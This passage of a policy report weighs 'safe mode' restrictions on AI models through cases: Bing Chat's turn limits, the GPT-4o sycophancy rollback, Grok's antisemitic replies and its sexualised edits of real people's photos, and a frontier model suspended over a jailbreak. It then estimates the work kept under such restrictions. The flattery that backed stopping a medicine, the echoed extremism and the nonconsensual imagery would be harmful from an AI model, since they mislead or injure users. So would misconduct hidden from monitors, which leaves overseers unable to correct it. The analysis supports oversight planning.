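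Microsoft blamed long conversations. On 15 February, its *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that the chatbot could lose track of which question it was answering, or copy the tone of the person asking, in sessions of 15 or more questions. Both problems are plausible because the software sent the model the recent conversation, some search results and the company's standing instructions with every new question, as Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains. As a conversation grew, the model received more of its own earlier output, so one strange answer could shape the next.

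Microsoft first considered adding a tool that would let users restart a conversation when they wanted to, but two days later it made restarts compulsory. From 17 February, the chatbot ended each session after five turns (a turn is one question and its answer) and allowed each user 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* defended the limit by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Neither figure shows how many conversations ran past five turns but stayed well short of 50 messages, which are the ones the cap cut off with little reason.

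The five-turn cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. A wide margin made sense while nobody knew exactly where the trouble began, and Microsoft could impose the cap without a second model or a finished diagnosis. The cap did nothing about the chatbot's other faults. Fortune (2023) reported that users were also getting wrong financial calculations and wrong answers about the current year, and these errors could occur on the first turn.

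Users complained about losing long conversations. Microsoft had noticed that some people used the chatbot for entertainment and general exploration, which it had not fully foreseen, and they probably lost the most. The following week Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced a slightly higher limit and admitted that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. The limits then rose in steps:

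| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The figures after the first two rows come from Digital Trends (2023), Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023), Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

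By mid-March sessions could again reach 15 turns, the length at which the trouble had started. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, and in the meantime engineers had added tags that helped it track where each piece of text came from. Repairing the fault and then loosening the limit in small steps is a good way to leave a restricted state. But Microsoft's posts gave no failure rate for any step, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the tags.

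The limit also outlasted the emergency. In April, Microsoft was still describing it as a guard against "conversational drift" and evaluating other remedies. A cap was still in place on 1 June, 104 days after the first one.

### GPT-4o and the return to an earlier version

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using the chatbot every week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

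OpenAI watched the update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI took about five days from the first release to the end of the rollback. The rollback alone took 24 hours, while the drill targets suggested earlier would allow 15 minutes. A delay that long is tolerable when the fault is flattery and a new system prompt has already removed much of it, but not when agents are breaking into other companies' servers.

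OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account of how this happened. Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the ratings rewarded agreement. Together with other changes, they weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

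OpenAI's tests before release missed the fault for a related reason. The company ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small group of real users, but none of these measured sycophancy. The people in the trial seemed to like the new model. However, the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well in it. A slower release would not have helped much unless OpenAI had also used a different measure.

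Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were good, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. An operator deciding whether to end a safe mode faces the same choice and should keep the mode on if experienced testers have doubts that the measurements cannot explain.

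Users lost little beyond some work on memory and fresher data, since they went back to a version they had been using the week before. OpenAI did not restore the update and said that it was testing new fixes. The rollback is the clearest example of a provider replacing a suspect model with an older one, but it was an easy case because the earlier version had been out of service for only days and already worked with customers' requests. That version was also too similar to the suspect model to serve as a fallback for a deeper fault. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

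### Grok's replies and Grok's images

The Grok chatbot answers people publicly on the social network X and also in private chats. Its developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), restricted it twice within about six months.

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed software behind Grok's public replies and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Over the next day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X.

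Staff had noticed the posts that morning and immediately began to investigate. Sixteen hours after 11 pm is about 3 pm, so Grok must have kept posting for roughly three hours or more while they looked for the cause. Pausing the replies first would have barely inconvenienced X's users.

Grok stopped replying in public, but people could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The restriction disabled only the function that was doing the damage. It did not remove what Grok had already published, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company was still deleting posts that evening.

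xAI then ran experiments with the instructions to find the lines at fault. The lines told Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together they led it to echo whatever extremism was already in a thread. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new instructions. It explained all this late on Friday 11 July, and Grok was posting again by the time Engadget reported the explanation. The fault was in written instructions that staff could read and delete, and few faults in a model's own training would be so easy to find.

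The second restriction went much worse. In early January 2026 people were using Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so. Researchers cited by Nolan (2026) found that it had been producing thousands of such sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. By 9 January xAI had limited image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. Lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective". The separate Grok app still made images for non-subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

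Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation. On 14 January xAI announced a stricter rule for all users, including subscribers. It said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would block such content wherever it broke local law. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that when the Associated Press checked the next morning, free users could still edit images through a button on X, on Grok's website and in its app. A free account in California could still generate pictures of people in bikinis.

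xAI had restricted the chatbot's account on X, while the same function remained available through at least three other routes. The same mistake would defeat a safe mode, because a feature flag works only if every product that offers the function checks it. It takes one person with a free account and a list of the company's products to test this, and xAI should have done so before its announcement.

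xAI defended the subscriber limit on the grounds that it could hold paying users to account. There is something in this, since a payment record makes a person easier to trace, but the limit did not make the function any less harmful. The company gave no end date for the stricter rule. That is right for a practice that should never have been possible, and it means that January offers no example of how to lift a restriction.

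### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US export-control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

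The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Such a rule can keep some of the people best able to diagnose a fault from accessing the model when the company needs them.

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail, and the company received the evidence only verbally. It understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5 that exposed abilities weaker models turned out to have as well. It objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases if the same standard were applied to every company. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

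Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and all of Anthropic's other models. How well they coped is mostly unknown. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which presents a white paper by two of the university's academics, says that users in allied countries lost access without warning. It does not say how many had a substitute ready, what work stopped, or how long they took to switch. The suspension is also a poor test of how customers cope with losing a model, because Fable 5 was three days old and few could have depended on it. A company that lost a model it had used for a year would have far more to rebuild.

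Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with its stricter new classifier. Researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre had already tested both the old and the new safeguards. For the first week, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic gave no safety reason for that limit, which may have been about capacity or price.

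The suspension shows that a company can withdraw its newest model within hours while keeping the rest of its service running. It also shows that a provider can restrict one group of users only if it already knows who belongs to the group. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. Such checks intrude on privacy, and some users would leave. A safe mode that reserved the best model for hospitals or security teams would also require the provider to identify who qualifies, although keeping a list of approved organisations is much easier than establishing every user's nationality.

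The Surrey white paper, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, raises a further problem for customers who plan to fall back on another provider's model. The US government has reportedly considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open-weight models. If it asked its allies to do the same, customers in those countries would depend on decisions in Washington for both their main model and their substitute. The paper recommends running frontier models on local machines and negotiating guarantees of access between governments. Customers choosing a fallback should therefore consider which government could withdraw it, as well as which company trained it.

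Anthropic also proposed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which could make the next response more proportionate. The draft, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores four things:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

The June technique would score low on the first point. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It did not specify the measures, but a safe mode would be an obvious candidate.

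### Changes in the autumn of 2026

A later change looked similar from the outside but was not an emergency measure. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the reduction in flattery may not have caused the errors. An emergency correction made overnight could easily have similar side effects that nobody has had time to measure.

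Elon Musk cut the usage limits of Grok Bot, an agent product, because it cost too much to run. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* describes users who found their weekly allowance gone days early and learned the reason only after one of them asked Musk. Customers could easily mistake an unexplained safe-mode cap for similar cost-cutting.

### How the cases compare

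| Case | Measure used | Time until the first restriction | What users lost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Limit on session length | 10 days after launch | Long conversations | Microsoft raised the limit six times in 104 days |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Earlier model | About 3 days after release began | A few recent improvements | OpenAI kept the earlier version and worked on new fixes |
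| Grok, July 2025 | One function off | 16 hours after the change | Public replies | Replies returned within days of the repair |
| Grok, January 2026 | One function limited | A week or more after the images spread | Some free image tools | xAI gave no end date |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Newest model withdrawn | Same day as the order | Both models, for up to 19 days or longer | Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier |

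Most of the technical steps were fast. The delays came earlier, while staff watched an update, looked for a cause or argued about whether a complaint was serious. An automatic pause rule would have shortened the GPT-4o and July Grok cases more than any improvement in the switching software.

Most of these details come from the companies themselves. The Associated Press's check in January is the only case here in which an outsider tested a restriction the day after its announcement, and the restriction failed. Some of the other restrictions might have looked worse under the same test.

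The fault was also easy to see in every case. Users posted screenshots of Bing and ChatGPT, Grok's antisemitic posts were public, and researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. A model that hid its misconduct would not be exposed in these ways, so the 16 hours of July 2025 are weak evidence of how quickly a company would detect it.

None of the models acted to resist its restriction, either. Bing's chatbot could be rude, but it could not raise its own turn limit, and its users were still asking Microsoft for basic features such as sending email. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more, and the four cases don't show how well a turn limit, a rollback or a withdrawn function would restrain them.

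No company combined a weaker model, disabled autonomy and human approval. Nobody approved individual actions in any of the four cases, so they provide no evidence about approval queues or errors that reviewers miss. The drawbacks of the four cases cannot simply be added to predict those of the full mode, because the restrictions affect one another. For example, an agent without its tools may give reviewers much less to check.

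## How much useful work the mode would keep

To find out how much useful work the whole mode would lose, an operator has to measure the loss from each restriction alone and then work out how far those losses overlap.

### What an older model loses

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. If the trend held, the best score in early December was about 169.5.

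*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. METR's original plot showed a doubling about every four months. The table uses that slower rate and starts from 40 hours for Astra.

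| Age | Best model of that date | Index | Estimated horizon | Share of today's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | about 169.5 | 67 hours | 100% |
| 3 months | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 40 hours | 59% |
| 6 months | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 24 hours | 35% |
| 12 months | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 8 hours | 13% |

A one-year-old model can complete tasks about one-eighth as long as today's best model can. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the fraction is one-tenth. The index gives nearly the same answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success, so 14 points is almost three doublings. But this agreement is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from fitting the index to METR's measurements.

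The loss from falling back to an older model may be growing faster at Anthropic. METR found that the company's index of its own models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At that pace, a six-month-old Anthropic model is as far behind as an 11-month-old one used to be. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

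A provider would usually fall back on its own older model, and the loss in performance would depend on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.1 scores 56.3% on a coding benchmark, about a fifth below the 69.9% of Fable 5.2, which came out about ten weeks later. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the older model scores 27.6 against 64.9. OpenAI reports a smaller difference between models a similar time apart. According to its figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is 5.2 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of professional work. Companies publish such comparisons to sell the newer model, so they probably choose tests that show larger losses than most customers would notice.

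### Why the scores mislead

Many everyday requests do not need the newest model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi expects Fable 5.2 to be no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and worth using mainly on difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort as the default.

In a small VentureBeat test, described in Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, testers planted five kinds of fault in a working program of about 8,400 lines and gave each model three attempts at each. Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts and Opus 5.5 in nine, which is too close to rank them. Every model, including two much cheaper Chinese ones, fixed the simplest fault every time, and none fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. A customer who switches to an older model loses out only on the tasks in between, which the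 newer model can do and the older one cannot.

Many real tasks are still beyond any model working alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Customers who use AI for such work already have people correcting it, and those people would have more to correct with an older model.

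Naam goes further and argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. He uses data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff to calculate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The index's estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If he is right, a company that goes back to models from six months earlier would shorten the tasks it can safely delegate by far less than two thirds.

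OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Reverting in October to the March agents would therefore have halved the success rate on the shorter tasks and cut it by more than 60% on the longer ones. How much useful work this loses depends on how many failures the user can tolerate. A researcher who can run an agent four times and keep the one good result would lose a lot, but a clerk who needs nearly every attempt to be right could not have delegated these tasks even to the October agents.

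The OpenAI comparison has two weaknesses. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and some of the gain probably came from better agent software, which a fallback model could still use.

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which tested people working with a model, as they would in safe mode. The study randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months before Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active time to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so work with the older model went at about 55% of the speed. This was a pilot on a single task, and a task with one measurable goal suits a strong model unusually well. Still, it shows that benchmark scores can also understate the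 loss. The four-month gap is worth about five index points, but here it nearly doubled the time the job took.

### The work that needs autonomy

Disabling agents would disrupt some customers' work far more than others'. The Anthropic study that measured how often users skip approvals also found many agents in software development and very few elsewhere.

OpenAI's researchers are probably close to the extreme in agent use. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. Even if safe mode let each researcher watch one agent for a full eight-hour day, 82% of those agent hours would be lost.

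Agent hours are a poor measure of value, though, because an agent can run for hours and fail. OpenAI's agents succeed in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. Safe mode would keep most question answering if users pasted in the material themselves, but it would lose monitoring, the most successful of the three tasks, because that is background work.

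People are also more involved in long tasks than one would expect from their length. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

In a survey, OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that a team without agents would keep 60% of its output, because 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them. The true figure is higher if a shrinking team would drop its least valuable work first. The answers are stated preferences about the company's own product, so they are better evidence of the order of magnitude than of the exact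 share.

At other companies, agents finish less. On a benchmark of business workflows, the best model in Hindustan Times' comparison scored 53.9%, so a firm that hands such workflows to agents already needs people to step in on many of them. Safe mode would still rule out some work entirely. In an Anthropic experiment, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, which no version of safe mode would allow.

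### What approval adds

Requiring human approval reduces useful work most when every job ends in a consequential action. Suppose an agent prepares and submits 300 insurance claims a day for a hospital's billing office. Without the agent, clerks would need 20 minutes per claim, or 100 hours a day.

In safe mode, a person approves each claim before it goes out. At three minutes each and $30 an hour, approval costs $1.50 a claim and takes 15 hours a day. If reviewers also refuse 14% of good requests, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, clerks have to redo 42 sound claims by hand, which takes another 14 hours. The office then spends 29 hours a day instead of 100, and so keeps 71% of the labour that the agent saved.

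Claims would also have to wait for review. Two reviewers on an eight-hour day would be busy 94% of the time, and by the same waiting model as before, each claim would wait about 22 minutes on average. Many would miss the gate's 30-minute deadline. A third reviewer cuts the wait to about a minute but brings the daily total to 38 hours, so the office keeps 62% of its savings. The delay hardly matters for a claim that can go out any time that week, but it adds up in jobs that need several approvals in a row. Five approvals, each with a 12-minute wait and a three-minute review, add 75 minutes.

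### A software team in safe mode

A larger share of a software team's work needs an agent and a smaller share needs approval, because an engineer can approve several hours of an agent's work by reviewing one merge. Suppose a team of ten produces 100 units of output a week, split as in the table, and falls back on a six-month-old model. The percentages are low and high estimates of how much of each kind of work the team would keep under each restriction alone.

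| Kind of work | Units | Older model | No autonomy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work without a model | 35 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions and drafts | 20 | 80–95% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent work that an engineer watches | 25 | 55–90% | 40–70% | 90–98% |
| Unattended agent work | 20 | 35–80% | 0–20% | 75–95% |
| Output that remains | 100 | 72–93 | 65–77 | 93–99 |

Four of the percentages for the older model have some evidence behind them. For watched work, 55% comes from METR's pilot and 90% from VentureBeat's nine successes against ten. For unattended work, 35% is the share of the time horizon left after six months, and 80% is Fable 5.1's coding score as a share of Fable 5.2's. Those two models are only ten weeks apart, so 80% is generous.

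The other figures are guesses. Without agent functions, engineers would run the code themselves and paste the results into a chat, which might preserve 40–70% of the work that agents used to do under their supervision. They would do at most a fifth of the unattended work by hand. The approval column allows for good requests that reviewers refuse or let expire.

Multiplying the surviving shares within each row gives the combined effect of the restrictions, which leaves the team with 56 to 72 units. Adding up the three separate losses would leave only 29 units in the low case, because it counts the same unattended work as lost several times. Between a third and 58% of the 65 units that involve a model survive. Multiplying assumes that the restrictions do not make each other worse, but an older model's failed attempts can lengthen the approval queue.

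The survey of OpenAI's researchers suggests that a team without agents keeps about 60% of its useful work, slightly below the 65–77% estimated here for disabled autonomy alone. The two figures are compatible because most teams probably depend on agents less than those researchers do.

Applying the same percentages to other customers changes the picture a good deal. The division of work in each row is an assumption.

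| Customer | No model | Questions and drafts | Watched agents | Unattended agents | Output that remains | Harm the mode must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office that mostly asks questions | 60 | 30 | 7 | 3 | 85–93 | 17–37% |
| Software team | 35 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 56–72 | 42–68% |
| Largely automated shop | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 30–45 | 69–88% |

The last column applies the condition from the first worked example, that the share of harm prevented must exceed *D*/*S*, the loss from the mode divided by the loss from a shutdown. Here a shutdown loses all the work that involves a model, so *D*/*S* for the software team is at best 28/65, or 42%. People would do some of that work by hand during a shutdown, which lowers *S* and raises the share of harm the mode must prevent.

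A safe mode that contains only 40% of the danger can still be the right choice for the office. For the automated shop, the mode is not much better than a shutdown unless it contains nearly all of the danger. The shop should therefore plan as if its provider will switch the service off, and have enough people to run the essential part of the business by hand. A provider with many customers of both kinds could reasonably keep the chat service running and shut down the agent service.

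### Customers who leave

These estimates assume that customers stay, but many would have good reason to leave. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index in July 2026, a little over four months after closed models passed that level in March. If the lag is still the same in December, the best open-weight model would score about 164. That is about two points below a three-month-old fallback and two points above a six-month-old one, both within Epoch's margin of error. The open-weight model would be nine points ahead of a one-year-old fallback, enough by Naam's rule to handle tasks more than three times as long.

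The objection is stronger than that comparison suggests, because an outside model also comes with its agent functions enabled. For unattended work, even a fairly weak agent is better than none. Customers also have options besides open-weight models. If Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.2, its customers could use Fable 5.1, which scores 56.3% on the coding benchmark in Hindustan Times' comparison, or switch to GPT-6 Astra, which scores 65.5%.

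The number of customers who would switch providers depends mostly on how long the mode lasts. If the software team switched to an outside model as good as the six-month-old fallback, with full autonomy and its usual approvals, it would produce 72 to 93 units a week instead of 56 to 72 by the earlier estimates, a gain of 16 to 20. If two of its ten engineers need a week to adapt prompts, tools and tests, the team loses 20 units of work and makes up the loss in about one week to nine days. This customer would therefore stay through a three-day safe mode but leave during one that lasted a month.

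Preparation shortens that period. Security executives interviewed by ITPro advise companies not to depend on a single provider, and a company that has followed this advice can switch on the first day. They also expect large companies to be able to afford several models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on one. Some small companies may switch anyway because of price. In VentureBeat's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in only four of 15 attempts, but each success cost 25 cents, against $3.22 for Opus 5.5 and $8.90 for Fable 5.2.

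Whether customers leaving affects safety depends on the emergency. If the suspect model is misaligned, a customer who moves to an unrelated model has stopped using the suspect one, which was the purpose of the safe mode. The provider loses revenue, but the danger does not grow as long as the new model does not share the fault. This is less reassuring if many customers give the new model more freedom than they gave the old one, since their approval rules and monitoring may not move with them.

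The reply fails if people are misusing the suspect model, because the attackers will be among the first to leave, perhaps for an open-weight model. The mode can still help if the suspect model is well ahead of every alternative in the dangerous field, since attackers then lose ability when they move. For example, it can help with a cyber model that is one generation ahead at break-ins, but not with one whose techniques every rival can reproduce.

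A provider can reduce the pressure on customers to leave by falling back on the newest model that passes its tests, since alternatives become more attractive with each month of the fallback model's age. Restoring watched agents before background tasks also helps, since watched work accounts for 25 of the software team's 65 units that involve a model. If a provider finds that it can trust only a year-old model, it should expect its most capable customers to leave within days. It should also say publicly what made the newer models unsafe, so that these customers do not switch to a closely related model.

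### The loss to cyber defenders

Slower work is riskier for security teams than for an ordinary office, because attackers can use the extra time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers may use, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. If a safe mode withdraws such a model, flaws like these stay open longer, and anyone with a good open-weight model can keep looking for them.

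Irregular's tests also give a rough idea of how much defenders would lose. Based on its results, a team that moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would solve fewer than half as many hard challenges. At that rate, a team that normally finds ten serious flaws a week would find four or five, and would miss about 17 during a three-week safe mode.

If the emergency is misuse, a provider can spare defenders most of this loss. Searching source code for flaws needs no internet access, so approved teams could keep using the strongest model in a closed environment, where it would take in code and produce a written report for a person to read. But they could no longer test flaws against live systems.

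If the model itself is suspect, the same arrangement is only partly safe. The team can check any flaw the model reports by testing whether it works, but can't tell which flaws the model found and left out. An unrelated model and an engineer should both examine any repair the suspect model writes before the team installs it, because that code will run on every customer's machine.
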